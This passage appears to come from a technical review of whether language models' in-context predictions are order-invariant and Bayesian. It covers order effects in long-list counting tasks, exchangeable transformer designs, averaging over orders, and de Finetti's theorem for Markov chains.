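A study from October 2026 extends the work on order to much longer prompts and newer models. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models a list of 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. They used five tasks:

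- deciding whether the answer to a maths problem is odd or even
- deciding whether a name refers to a person or a place
- deciding whether a text contains the word "the" once or more than once
- deciding whether a text is positive or negative
- deciding whether "java" means the island or the programming language

They kept only texts that two of the models had each classified correctly when they saw them individually.

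Each list had 1,100 texts with one label and 900 with the other. The same texts were arranged in seven orders. One was a random shuffle, and four put all the majority texts first, last, in the middle or at the two ends. In the other two, the labels alternated, with the 200 surplus majority texts in the middle or at the ends.

For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst arrangement. These are some of the results:

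| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40.0 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 46.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90.0 points |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.0% | 91.1 points |

Comparing the best and worst of seven arrangements somewhat exaggerates the effect of order. Most arrangements had 30 runs per model. If order made no difference and a model were right 60% of the time, its best and worst arrangements would still differ by a little over 20 points by chance. Gaps of 70 or 90 points are far larger than that, and even the smallest gap is about twice what chance would produce. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 are unreliable, though, because about 90% or more of their runs produced no usable answer, usually because they reached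 the output limit.

When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning limit for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 20,000 tokens to 100,000, the gap only fell from 62 points to 50, even though the share of runs without a usable answer fell from 34% to 1%. Telling the models to process every text, or to work in batches and add up the counts, did not consistently help. Order effects also appeared in lists of 100 texts, but tended to be larger in longer lists.

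The main effect was primacy. Models generally did best when the majority texts came first, and more than half of them did worst when those texts were in the middle. Some models also gave extra weight to the end. Gradients from three models provided estimates of how strongly each text influenced the answer. These estimates were highest near the beginning for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and rose most near the end for the two Gemma models. All three models gave much of the middle less weight than equal weighting would.

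The models' written reasoning suggests that order affects accuracy because the models often examine only the first part of the list. Chen and colleagues read 222 pieces of reasoning that had led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through texts from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. A model that does this will do well when the majority comes first and badly when it comes last. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model computes, but here it fits the accuracy results.

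Some of the reasoning also shows pattern-seeking. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the first 500 texts, found that the labels alternated strictly, and inferred that the whole list was balanced. It then checked only the last hundred or so of the remaining texts, which also alternated, and answered that the labels were tied, missing the surplus in the middle. In another run, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the same kind of alternation in the first 40 maths problems. It then solved several problems from the surplus block, all with even answers, but still concluded that the alternation continued throughout.

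The researchers created this alternation themselves, and a random shuffle of 2,000 texts would almost never produce it. The two runs show that a model can use the order as a shortcut, but they don't show how often it does so on ordinary lists.

Unlike in the coin experiments, the question here is about the majority among texts already in the prompt, so the correct answer is the same under every prior, including priors over sources with memory. An order effect can therefore only come from a failure to process the whole list, whereas with coin flips it could come from a reasonable belief that the coin has memory. But a model could be bad at surveying a long list and still make exchangeable predictions about the next item of a short one, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the model's predictions fit a prior over i.i.d. sources.

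The difference in task may also explain why models seem to favour recent flips in the coin experiments but early items in the long lists. In ordinary text, recent words are usually the best guide to the next word, so a model predicting the next flip could plausibly rely more on recent flips. Surveying 2,000 texts takes many steps, and a model that starts at the top and stops early will favour the first texts. No experiment here has tested this explanation by giving the same model both tasks.

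### Where reordering changes little

Order had a much smaller effect when Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. They gave the model 1,200 questions, each with eight worked examples shuffled into 16 random orders. The probability of the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 0.016 across the orders, and the model's chosen answer usually stayed the same. When they averaged the probabilities over the orders, the model got 359 questions wrong, including 319 that it had got wrong in every order.

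Small order effects on an exam like this are weak evidence of exchangeable learning, because the model answers mostly from what it learned in training, and eight examples about other questions add little beyond the format. To make a shuffling test informative, the tester also has to check that changing the examples themselves changes the prediction.

Specially trained models can learn from their examples and still be almost insensitive to order. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer that reads its input from left to right, so its design doesn't guarantee exchangeability. It was tested on 60 classification problems with 20 examples each, and its predictions differed very little across ten orders of each set. The predictions also stayed close to those of the ideal reference predictor, so the model must have been using its examples.

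Training on real data can have a similar effect. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen language models to predict people's choices in psychological experiments, using 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They then shuffled the earlier trials in two of these experiments. Shuffling did not change the models' predictions in the experiment with independent trials, but it did in the other, where the order carried information because a participant's responses determined which trial came next.

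## Can a transformer be trained or adapted to treat order as irrelevant?

A transformer can learn to ignore order almost completely if order carries no information in its training data. Making it exactly exchangeable is harder, because most methods guarantee the order condition but not the swap condition.

### Why next-item training leads to the posterior predictive

Suppose we make training sequences by drawing a coin's bias from a uniform prior and then tossing that coin repeatedly. About three-fifths of the sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails continue with heads, because 3/5 is the posterior predictive probability after that history. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the item that actually came next. If the network gives heads probability $q$ after this history, its average loss there, in bits, is

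$$-0.6 \log_2 q - 0.4 \log_2 (1-q)$$

The loss is smallest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.971 bits. A network that predicted the observed frequency of 2/3 would have a loss of 0.985 bits.

The argument works for any history and any number of symbols. If the next item is $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the network gives it probability $q(y)$, the average loss exceeds its minimum by

$$\sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

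This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. The best possible network therefore outputs the posterior predictive after every history that can occur, although it is not given the prior or the biases. If the data are i.i.d. given the source, as with the coins, the network's predictions are exchangeable.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Ortega and colleagues. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences made by drawing a hidden task from a prior, then drawing data from that task. The task can be a source with memory, and then the ideal predictions depend on order. A prior-data fitted network is a Bayes-filtered transformer whose training data are exchangeable. A prominent example is TabPFN, which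 learned from a large collection of synthetic datasets to predict one column of a table from the others.

A real network may fall short of this ideal because it is too small, was trained on too little data or has not reached the lowest possible loss. Mistakes after rare histories also have almost no effect on the average loss, so training does little to correct them.

### Networks with and without positional encodings

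Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on i.i.d. coin flips and varied only the positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the input. Four networks each had a different standard encoding, and a fifth had none. After training, the researchers shuffled histories of 20 and 40 flips into 500 orders and measured how much the predictions varied. The variance across orders was between about 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the networks with encodings, and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the network without one.

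They conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the encoding, not the architecture. However, the network without an encoding pools its inputs into a summary that is the same for every order, so it would have ignored order even without training. Its tiny variance is rounding error. Removing the encodings from an ordinary language model would not make it order-invariant, because each token could still use only the tokens before it, and rearranging the text changes which tokens those are.

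The other four networks are more informative because they could have used order and had to learn not to. A variance of 4 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002, about a fiftieth of the order effect that Chlon and colleagues measured in GPT-4o mini after 20 flips. Training on suitable data removed nearly all the order effect on typical histories.

Random shuffles reveal little about unusual histories, such as ten 1s followed by ten 0s. Under the prior used in training, about one sequence in six million starts this way. The networks trained on about 256,000 sequences, so their training data probably included no such sequence.

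Chlon and colleagues also compared each network's log loss over 200 flips with that of the exact Bayesian rule for their training prior, a beta distribution with $a = b = 1/2$. The five networks' excess loss averaged 0.0017 to 0.0022 bits per flip over all sampled orders, but was 0.0049 to 0.0098 in the worst order. The Bayesian rule gives every order of a sequence the same probability, so an exchangeable network would have the same excess loss in every order. If the worst and average figures refer to orders of the same sequences, even the network without an encoding is not exchangeable, and it must fail the swap condition because it meets the order condition by construction.

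They also changed the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B without retraining it. Restarting the numbering at the beginning of each example reduced the variance across orders from 0.0051 to 0.00024 but raised the average log loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. Giving each example a random starting number left the variance at about 0.005 and raised the loss further, so the drop in variance did not come simply from disturbing the positions.

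In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, restarting the numbering raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A general-purpose model needs order information for many tasks, so removing it everywhere is impractical.

### Building exchangeability into the network

Ye and colleagues compared three ways to encourage exchangeability in transformers. They trained the models to learn a noisy linear relationship from pairs of inputs and outputs, a task for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian predictions. The first way, data augmentation, shuffles the pairs in the training sequences. These pairs were already i.i.d. given the relationship, so shuffling only supplied more sequences of the same kind. Shuffling real data that arrive in a meaningful order would change what the network learns.

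The second method is the training penalty mentioned earlier, which discourages violations of the martingale condition. The smoothing rule would incur no penalty, even though it gives extra weight to recent items.

The third method changes the attention mask, which controls which parts of the input each position can use. Ye and colleagues' "Exchangeable Transformer" has no positional encodings and combines each input with its output in a single token. It had 0.2 million parameters, compared with 9 million in the baseline version of GPT-2, and did much better than all the alternatives. After training on sequences of eight pairs, it predicted well on longer ones, while GPT-2 did poorly. GPT-2 did better without its positional encodings.

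The Exchangeable Transformer's rollouts also gave a better approximation to the exact posterior over the linear relationship. How good this was depended heavily on the training length and on the number of input variables, as these KL divergences from the exact posterior show (lower is better):

| Pairs per training sequence | One input variable | Eight input variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.65 | 12.61 |
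| 8 | 0.08 | 6.19 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The posterior was still badly wrong with eight input variables and short training sequences, so designing a network to be exchangeable doesn't guarantee that it will learn the right prior.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, a later paper from an overlapping group at Columbia University, pointed out that such masks enforce only the order condition. It also found no benefit from them on data generated from random smooth curves. An ordinary left-to-right mask did about as well at the training length and roughly 10% better on longer sequences, and it used training data up to 20% more efficiently. This suggests that some of the Exchangeable Transformer's advantage over GPT-2 came from its other changes, such as combining each input with its output, although the two studies used different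 tasks.

Order-invariant masks also make rollouts require more computation. When every item can use every other item, adding one changes the network's internal representations of all the others, so the network has to recompute them. The computation needed to generate $T$ items grows as $T^3$, compared with $T^2$ for a left-to-right mask, which lets the network store and reuse earlier results.

For data with two symbols, combining the second and third methods would in principle make a network exchangeable. The martingale and swap conditions are the same equation when there are only two symbols, so a network is exchangeable if it ignores the order of its history and satisfies the martingale condition after every history. In practice, training can only make the penalty small on the histories it samples.

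The same problem arises with neural processes, networks that predict the values of an unknown function at many points at once. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) describes a design that leaves out order-based positional encodings, so the order of the known points and of the points to be predicted makes no difference. But the design doesn't guarantee consistency. For example, the prediction for one point may change when the network also predicts a second point. Training encourages consistency because the known and predicted points in each training example come from the same underlying function.

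### TabPFN and weaker conditions

TabPFN has a similar order-invariant mask, but according to Fortini and colleagues, Nagler and Rügamer found that it violates the martingale condition. Another study found that it also violates Battiston and Cappello's weaker condition, which requires the martingale gaps to have a finite sum. TabPFN is one of the leading models for tabular data, so a network can be very useful without being exchangeable.

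Fortini and colleagues propose still weaker "signed conditions", which allow upward and downward drifts to cancel. For example, suppose the $k$th gap has size $0.1/k$. The sizes have an infinite sum, but if the signs alternate (0.1, −0.05, 0.033 and so on), the running total settles at about 0.069. The earlier conditions ignore the signs, so they rule out this sequence.

They tested the signed conditions on a Bayes-filtered transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior, and their diagnostics were consistent with the conditions. They describe this as the first positive evidence that a trained network of this kind meets any known condition for recovering a posterior from predictions alone. This is much weaker than evidence of exchangeability, because a network can meet the signed conditions and still violate the martingale condition.

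What the signed conditions provide is a way to estimate uncertainty without rollouts. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the prediction caused by the $k$th item, the posterior variance after $n$ items is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2$$

Under Laplace's rule, the $k$th flip moves the prediction by the difference between the flip and the previous prediction, divided by $k+2$. Multiplying by $k$ roughly cancels the division, so for a coin of bias $\theta$ the formula gives about $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which is close to the exact posterior variance. The trained transformer's estimate after 200 flips closely matched the exact posterior. The formula needs only the network's successive predictions for the observed data, so it takes much less computation than generating hundreds of long continuations.

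### Fine-tuning on human choices

The August 2026 fine-tuning study by Oh and Gobet, described earlier, suggests that language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters can learn from real data when to ignore order.

In the first experiment, 768 participants repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the trials were independent. The fine-tuned models' predictions had almost no variance across 50 random orders of a participant's earlier trials. In the second experiment, 1,295 participants chose between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later, and order did affect the predictions. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so shuffling produced sequences that the procedure could never have generated.

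Unlike a mask that always ignores order, fine-tuning let the same models treat the two experiments differently. But Oh and Gobet had only one experiment of each kind, because most of the experiments in their data involve some dependence between trials. The result for the first experiment is also less convincing because they didn't show that earlier trials affected the predictions at all. A model that based its predictions only on the similarity of the three objects in each set would be order-invariant without learning anything about the participant.

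### Averaging over orders at prompt time

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can reduce order effects without retraining it by shuffling the examples several times and averaging the predictions. If the standard deviation across random orders is $\sigma$, the average over $k$ independently chosen orders has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. For GPT-4o mini after 20 flips, $\sigma$ was about 0.10, so the average over 16 orders would have a standard deviation of about 0.025, and reaching 0.01 would take about 100 queries.

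Chlon and colleagues measured exponents of −0.498 and −0.499 for this decline, where the formula predicts −0.5. Any predictor would show the same decline, because it comes from averaging independent samples. Averaging also doesn't remove errors common to all orders. If a model gives heads too high a probability in every order, the average will be too high as well.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* proves that when the examples are i.i.d. given the task, averaging a predictor's outputs over all orders of the examples never increases its expected squared error. At least one optimal predictor is therefore order-invariant. A similar guarantee holds for log loss. For example, if a predictor gives the correct answer probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in another, the average log loss is 0.51 (using natural logarithms), while the log loss of the averaged probability, 0.65, is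 0.43.

The measured gains from averaging over orders vary widely. When Chlon and colleagues averaged over 16 orders on the MMLU exam, the log loss fell only from 0.7235 to 0.7212, and accuracy did not change significantly. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, averaging over eight orders reduced the log loss from 1.54 to 1.49, while accuracy stayed near 43%. In a third test, models answered questions using up to 60 passages of evidence, and averaging over different orders of the passages reduced the log loss per token by 0.104 for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

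An alternative that takes less compute is to sort the examples into a fixed order before the model reads them. This satisfies the order condition exactly and needs only one query, but the chosen order may distort the prediction. For instance, a model that gives recent items extra weight would favour whichever symbol the sort puts last.

A model might also learn to sort its input internally. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a left-to-right transformer made only of attention layers cannot learn to restore the standard order of a shuffled input, even if the input describes how it was shuffled. Adding blank scratch tokens makes this possible. Practical language models also have other kinds of layers, so the proof doesn't directly cover them.

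Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, combine averaging with a second step aimed at the martingale condition. They want to separate uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by a lack of examples. They add an extra question to the prompt and average the model's prediction for the original question over the answers it might give to the extra one. Under the martingale condition, this average would equal the model's prediction without the extra question. They discard any extra question for which the two predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

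The filter keeps the questions on which the model behaves coherently and leaves the model unchanged. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing the filter is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian behaviour. The resulting estimate of uncertainty due to a lack of examples was better than total uncertainty at detecting questions from an unfamiliar dataset in four of six pairings of datasets, and worse in the other two.

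### Averaging predictions or averaging whole sequences

Even averaging next-item predictions over every possible order doesn't produce an exchangeable predictor. Take the predictor that starts with equal chances and then always gives probability 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol. In a random order of a history with $s$ ones in $n$ items, the last symbol is a 1 with probability $s/n$. The averaged prediction for a 1 is therefore

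$$\frac{s}{n} \times \frac{2}{3} + \left(1 - \frac{s}{n}\right) \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{s}{3n}$$

This prediction depends only on the counts, so the order condition holds. But after a single 1, the next two items are "1 then 0" with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and "0 then 1" with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These probabilities differ, so the swap condition fails.

We can instead average the probabilities of whole sequences. For a fixed length $n$, we give each sequence the average of the probabilities that the model assigns to all its reorderings:

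$$\bar{p}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} p(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)})$$

Rearranging the sequence only changes the order in which we add up the same terms, so the result is exactly exchangeable. For two 1s and a 0, the two kinds of averaging give:

| Sequence | Original predictor | Next-item predictions averaged | Whole sequences averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
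| 101 | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 011 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.093 |

Averaging next-item predictions gives every order of the history equal weight, however low a probability the model assigns it. This is like averaging Laplace's rule with a constant prediction of 1/2 without ever updating the weights. Averaging the probabilities of whole sequences treats the order as unknown and gives more weight to orders that make the history more probable.

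We can easily sample from the averaged distribution by generating a sequence from the model and shuffling it. Predicting the next item after a given history is harder, because the average includes arrangements in which the new item comes before some of the old ones. We have to score each candidate item in every position, over all orders of the history. For long prompts, we can only approximate this, using a sample of the orders.

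The averaged distribution is also exchangeable only for the length we chose, so it may fit a prior over i.i.d. sources only approximately. Different lengths can give different predictions. For the predictor that favours repeats, the averaged probability of a second 1 after a first is 0.667 if we fix the length at two items, 0.630 at three, 0.547 at ten and 0.505 at a hundred. In a long sequence, two randomly chosen items are usually far apart and nearly independent, so the averaged distribution approaches that of a fair coin and the first symbol has almost no effect on the prediction for the second.

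## Does failing the test show that a model is not Bayesian?

A failed test shows that a model's predictions, for the prompts tested, fit no prior over i.i.d. sources. They could still fit another reasonable prior, because an exact Bayesian who suspects that order matters also fails the test. How much a failure counts against a model depends largely on the information in the prompt about the order of the data.

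### The case for yes

Falck and colleagues hypothesize that in-context learning is Bayesian when the data are exchangeable. In their drug trial, the design guarantees that the order of the patients carries no information. A statistician who knows this and still changes her forecast when someone rearranges the patients' records has made a mistake, because every prior over the drug's success rate gives exchangeable predictions.

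They also argue that a predictor that learns quickly from exchangeable data presumably has to detect, at least roughly, that the data are exchangeable, and that its predictions should then stop depending on the order of the data. They respond to the suggestion that a failing model might be Bayesian with a strange prior by saying that this could be just as concerning.

They go too far in writing that a model that fails does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". The next-token probabilities of every language model are conditional probabilities of the distribution that it defines over whole sequences. A failing model assigns different probabilities to some reorderings of the same data, which is a mistake only if the information given to the predictor is good reason to treat order as irrelevant. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026)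 treats exchangeability as an assumption about how the data within a task arise, not about the network that predicts them.

### A Bayesian who suspects a pattern

Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 0.9 to a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, and 0.1 to a source that strictly alternates and is equally likely to start with either symbol. She then sees six symbols, three of each:

| History | Probability under the coin | Probability under alternation | Posterior weight on alternation | Prediction of a 1 |
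|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010101 | 1/140 | 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 000111 | 1/140 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both predictions are exact applications of Bayes' rule to the same counts, and they differ by 0.44.

She also fails the martingale condition. After 010101, she gives probability 0.06 to a 1 in the seventh position and 0.94 to a 1 in the eighth. She isn't treating her own output as evidence, though Falck and colleagues would diagnose "introspective hallucination". Her forecast for the eighth symbol is 0.94 now, and her forecasts after each possible seventh symbol also average 0.94. The two match for any fixed position under any prior. The martingale test compares forecasts for different positions, so a difference is an error only if the positions are interchangeable.

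Her wider prior makes her learning only slightly less efficient. Six flips of a fair coin alternate perfectly only about 3% of the time. The first repeat rules out the alternating source, and from then on her predictions follow Laplace's rule. So a predictor can learn quickly from i.i.d. data without assuming in advance that the data are i.i.d. But her order effects should also disappear quickly on ordinary coin flips, and so should those of a model defended in this way.

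### De Finetti's theorem for sources with memory

A Markov chain is a source in which the probability of the next item depends only on the current item. Both of the Bayesian's hypotheses are Markov chains, because the alternating source always switches and the coin has the same chance of a 1 whatever the current item is. A version of de Finetti's theorem covers priors whose hypotheses are all Markov chains.

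A predictor is Markov exchangeable if the probability it gives a sequence depends only on the sequence's first item and its counts of transitions between items. The sequences 00101 and 01001 both start with 0 and contain one move from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, so a Markov exchangeable predictor must give them the same probability. It can give a different probability to 01010, which has the same number of 1s but different transitions. For example, the Bayesian described earlier who allows one flip of memory gives 00101 and 01001 probability 1/48 each, and 01010 probability 1/18, if she starts with equal chances for the first symbol.

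Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that a recurrent sequence is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. Recurrent means that the sequence returns to its first item infinitely often, with probability one. If $Q_{ab}$ is the probability of moving from $a$ to $b$, and $N_{ab}$ is the number of such moves in the sequence, then given the first item

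$$p(x_2, \dots, x_n \mid x_1) = \int \prod_{a,b} Q_{ab}^{\,N_{ab}}\; d\pi(Q)$$

The prior $\pi$ is now over tables of transition probabilities. As in the original theorem, the sequence determines the prior, which is the distribution of the long-run transition frequencies.

Without recurrence, a Markov exchangeable process need not be a mixture of Markov chains. For example, a process that always produces exactly three 0s followed by 1s forever is Markov exchangeable, because no other sequence has the same start and the same transition counts. But no mixture of Markov chains always produces this sequence, since a chain that can both stay at 0 and leave it might leave before or after the third 0.

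Fortini and Petrone connect mixtures of recurrent Markov chains to ordinary exchangeability by listing, for each symbol, the items that came immediately after it. In such a mixture, rearranging any one of these lists leaves the probabilities unchanged, so de Finetti's original theorem applies to each list. We can also build such a sequence from Pólya urns, one for each symbol. After a 0 we draw from the urn labelled 0, after a 1 from the urn labelled 1, and each time we return the ball with another of the same colour.

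Aswadi and colleagues extend the definition to sources that remember more than one previous item. A finite version also exists for limited context windows. Zaman (1986) showed in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* that a short stretch of a finite sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains if the sequence is stationary and Markov exchangeable.

### Which order effects could a wider prior explain?

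A prior over Markov chains can explain why a model's prediction depends on the latest flip or on how often the flips have alternated. One such prior produces about as much variation across orders as GPT-4o mini showed after 20 flips, but only about half as much as it showed after 200.

Matching the amount of variation is weak evidence. A tester could check the prior much more directly by rearranging the flips while preserving the first flip and all the transition counts. Under any prior over Markov chains, this must leave the prediction unchanged. For example, a sequence of 20 flips that starts with 0, ends with 1, and has ten of each symbol in five runs each can be arranged in 15,876 ways with the same transition counts and first flip. The coin-shuffling experiments described earlier kept only the number of 1s fixed, so they can't distinguish a model with a prior over Markov chains from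 one that is sensitive to order in some other way.

Recency that extends over many items would fail this check. The smoothing rule from earlier predicts a 1 with probability 0.492 after 00101 and 0.466 after 01001. To explain this difference, we need a different prior, such as one over coins whose bias changes with time. That prior is reasonable for many things, but not for a coin described as having a fixed bias.

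Primacy is harder to defend. A prior could include sources whose first few items determine everything that follows, but there is little reason to expect a coin to behave like that. No prior can justify a wrong answer about which label is more common in a list in the model's context.

A flexible enough prior can explain any order effect, however, because every language model fits the trivial prior in which each complete sequence is its own hypothesis. Anyone who defends a model by appealing to a wider prior therefore has to specify it, preferably before seeing the results, and then test the model against the conditions the prior implies.

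Feder and Urbanke did this with small transformers, for which they could choose the prior. In one experiment, they generated sequences from 64 symbols, with a new table of transition probabilities for each sequence. A setting called depth controlled how strongly the next symbol depended on the current one, and at depth zero the symbols were i.i.d. They trained one transformer on these sequences. They trained another on the same kind of sequences but shuffled everything after the first symbol, so that it could learn about the frequencies of symbols but not their order.

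On ordered test sequences of depth three, the first network's loss on the prediction after 64 symbols was 0.263 bits lower than the second's. An exact Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.262 bits lower than that of a Bayesian predictor that used only frequencies. The first network would fail a test of exchangeability because it had learned to use order about as well as the exact Bayesian predictor.

At depth zero, both the first network and the exact Bayesian did worse than their counterparts that ignored order. The data were i.i.d., but the Bayesian's prior allowed for the possibility that order mattered, so the order of the data affected its predictions and made them worse. Failing the test on i.i.d. data therefore doesn't show that a predictor is not Bayesian.

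These networks had at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke expect that a network will no longer match an exact Bayesian when its training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, as may well be the case for a large language model.

### "Bayesian in expectation, not in realization"

Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers' predictions depend on order but argue that the predictions can still be nearly optimal when averaged over random orders. They support this with two theorems about coin flips.

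Their first theorem limits the size of the order effect. It assumes that order can affect the prediction only through the average of the positional encodings at the positions of the 1s. Write $h$ for the log-odds of the prediction, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the encodings across positions, and $L$ for the greatest rate at which $h$ can change with that average. For $s$ ones in $n$ flips, the proof shows that across random orders

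$$\operatorname{Var}(h) \le L^2 \sigma^2\, \frac{s(n-s)}{n^2(n-1)}$$

The right-hand side is at most $L^2\sigma^2/(4(n-1))$, so the standard deviation shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $L$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed. Chlon and colleagues say the bound is not meant to predict the size of order effects in large models, where order can affect predictions in more complicated ways.

The second theorem is about code length, which is the total log loss over the sequence plus the cost of describing the network. For a coin of bias $p$, the expected code length over random sequences and random orders is

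$$C + nH(p) + O\!\left(\sqrt{n \log n}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the description length of the network, and $H(p)$ is the coin's entropy, the lowest average loss per flip that any predictor can achieve. The last term grows more slowly than $n$, so the average extra loss per flip goes to zero. The proof requires the network's prediction after $t$ flips to be within a constant times $1/\sqrt{t}$ of the observed frequency. Chlon and colleagues argue that attention can compute a running average, but only measurement can show whether a given language model stays this close to the frequency.

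Chlon and colleagues also claim that transformers with positional encodings "necessarily violate this invariance", so that violations are not evidence against Bayesian-like learning. The first theorem can't support this, because it gives only an upper limit on the order effect and so allows an effect of zero. Their small networks trained on i.i.d. flips are also evidence against the claim, since even those with positional encodings learned to ignore order almost completely. One of these networks used rotary encoding, as Qwen2.5-7B does, but the variance of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions across orders was more than ten thousand times as large. The histories differed slightly in length (20 and 16 items), but that can't explain such a large gap. Most of the order effect in the larger model must come from what it learned in training.

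Even if violations were unavoidable, the hypothesis that a model's predictions exactly fit a prior over i.i.d. sources would still be false, and the fact that they were unavoidable would explain why.

### Why a good average loss is not enough

Many predictors that are not exchangeable satisfy the second theorem's assumption. One example takes Laplace's prediction and moves it towards the last symbol by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. It stays close enough to the observed frequency to satisfy the assumption, but swapping the last two flips changes its prediction whenever they differ.

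The theorem also allows a lot of extra loss. An exact Bayesian with a smooth prior loses about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ more bits in total than a predictor that knows the bias, or roughly 7 bits over 10,000 flips. The theorem allows some unknown multiple of $\sqrt{n \log n}$, which is about 300 at that length.

Another version of the paper replaces the asymptotic bound with an exact identity. If the data come from the Bayesian's own model, the expected extra loss of any other predictor is the sum of the KL divergences between the Bayesian's predictions and the other predictor's. Chlon and colleagues used this measure to estimate the extra loss on the next flip after 256 flips, with 1% uniform guessing mixed into the models' predictions. They estimated 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version.

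These numbers are small compared with the 1 bit it takes to encode a fair flip. But after 256 flips, an exact Bayesian loses only about 0.003 bits on the next one from not knowing the coin's bias. The smaller model's extra loss is about seven times that, so it predicts roughly as well as a Bayesian who has seen only about 30 flips. An inequality in the same paper implies that, with an average extra loss of 0.020 bits, the predictions for two random orders can still differ by up to 0.17 (root mean square).

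Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with two predictors they call frequentist, the raw observed frequencies and Laplace's rule. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, mainly when there were few observations. This rules out the raw frequency as a simple alternative, since it gives probability zero to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Laplace's rule is the exact Bayesian answer under a uniform prior, so it is not an alternative to Bayesian prediction.

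Feder and Urbanke found much closer agreement with exact Bayesian predictions, but they caution that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." So they also tested their networks under conditions that never occurred in training. In one test, each symbol stood for a pair of hidden coordinates that changed independently. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the labels without signalling the change to the network or the exact Bayesian predictor. A Bayesian predictor that keeps reading the labels the old way never fully recovers. After 1,024 symbols, the losses of the Bayesian predictor and the network exceeded that of a predictor that knew the source by 2.299 and 2.309 bits per symbol, respectively. Shared mistakes like these are better evidence of posterior computation than a low average loss, because many good predictors would not make them.

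The scrambled labels also show that a Bayesian can keep failing, no matter how long the prompt is, if her prior leaves out the true source. A language model's errors on long lists of coin flips could have the same cause.

### How large a violation should count?

No trained network will satisfy the conditions exactly, so a tester has to decide which violations are small enough to ignore, and that depends on what the predictions are for. When GPT-4o mini was shown the same 20 flips in different orders, its predictions had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the average prediction is right and close to 1/2, this variation adds only about 0.03 bits per flip to the loss. But it typically moves the fair price of a bet that pays 100 euros if the next flip lands heads by about 10 euros.

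Falck and colleagues' threshold requires errors to shrink faster than $1/n$. Their plots show it as a band of width $0.1/n$, or 0.002 after 50 flips. They had to choose the factor of 0.1, because a requirement on how fast errors shrink doesn't set a maximum error at any particular length.

A more informative check compares the order effect with the uncertainty that an exact Bayesian would still have about the coin. The ratio of the two should fall if a model approximates a Bayesian better as the data accumulate. For GPT-4o mini, when half the flips were 1s, the ratio was about 0.97 after 20 flips and 1.41 after 200. The 95% intervals that Chlon and colleagues report for the variances give ranges of 0.70 to 1.25 and 1.26 to 1.55 for these ratios. The ratio may not have grown by much, but there is no sign that it fell.

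An approximate Bayesian can also be hard to distinguish from an exact Bayesian with a wider prior. Falck and colleagues tolerate occasional lapses in long rollouts. To explain why, they imagine a language model that maintains a hierarchy of possible tasks, such as predicting coin flips or holding a conversation, and updates its belief about the current task at every step. A model that did this correctly would be an exact Bayesian with a wider prior, and some of its apparent lapses would not be errors.

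### What the prompt has to say

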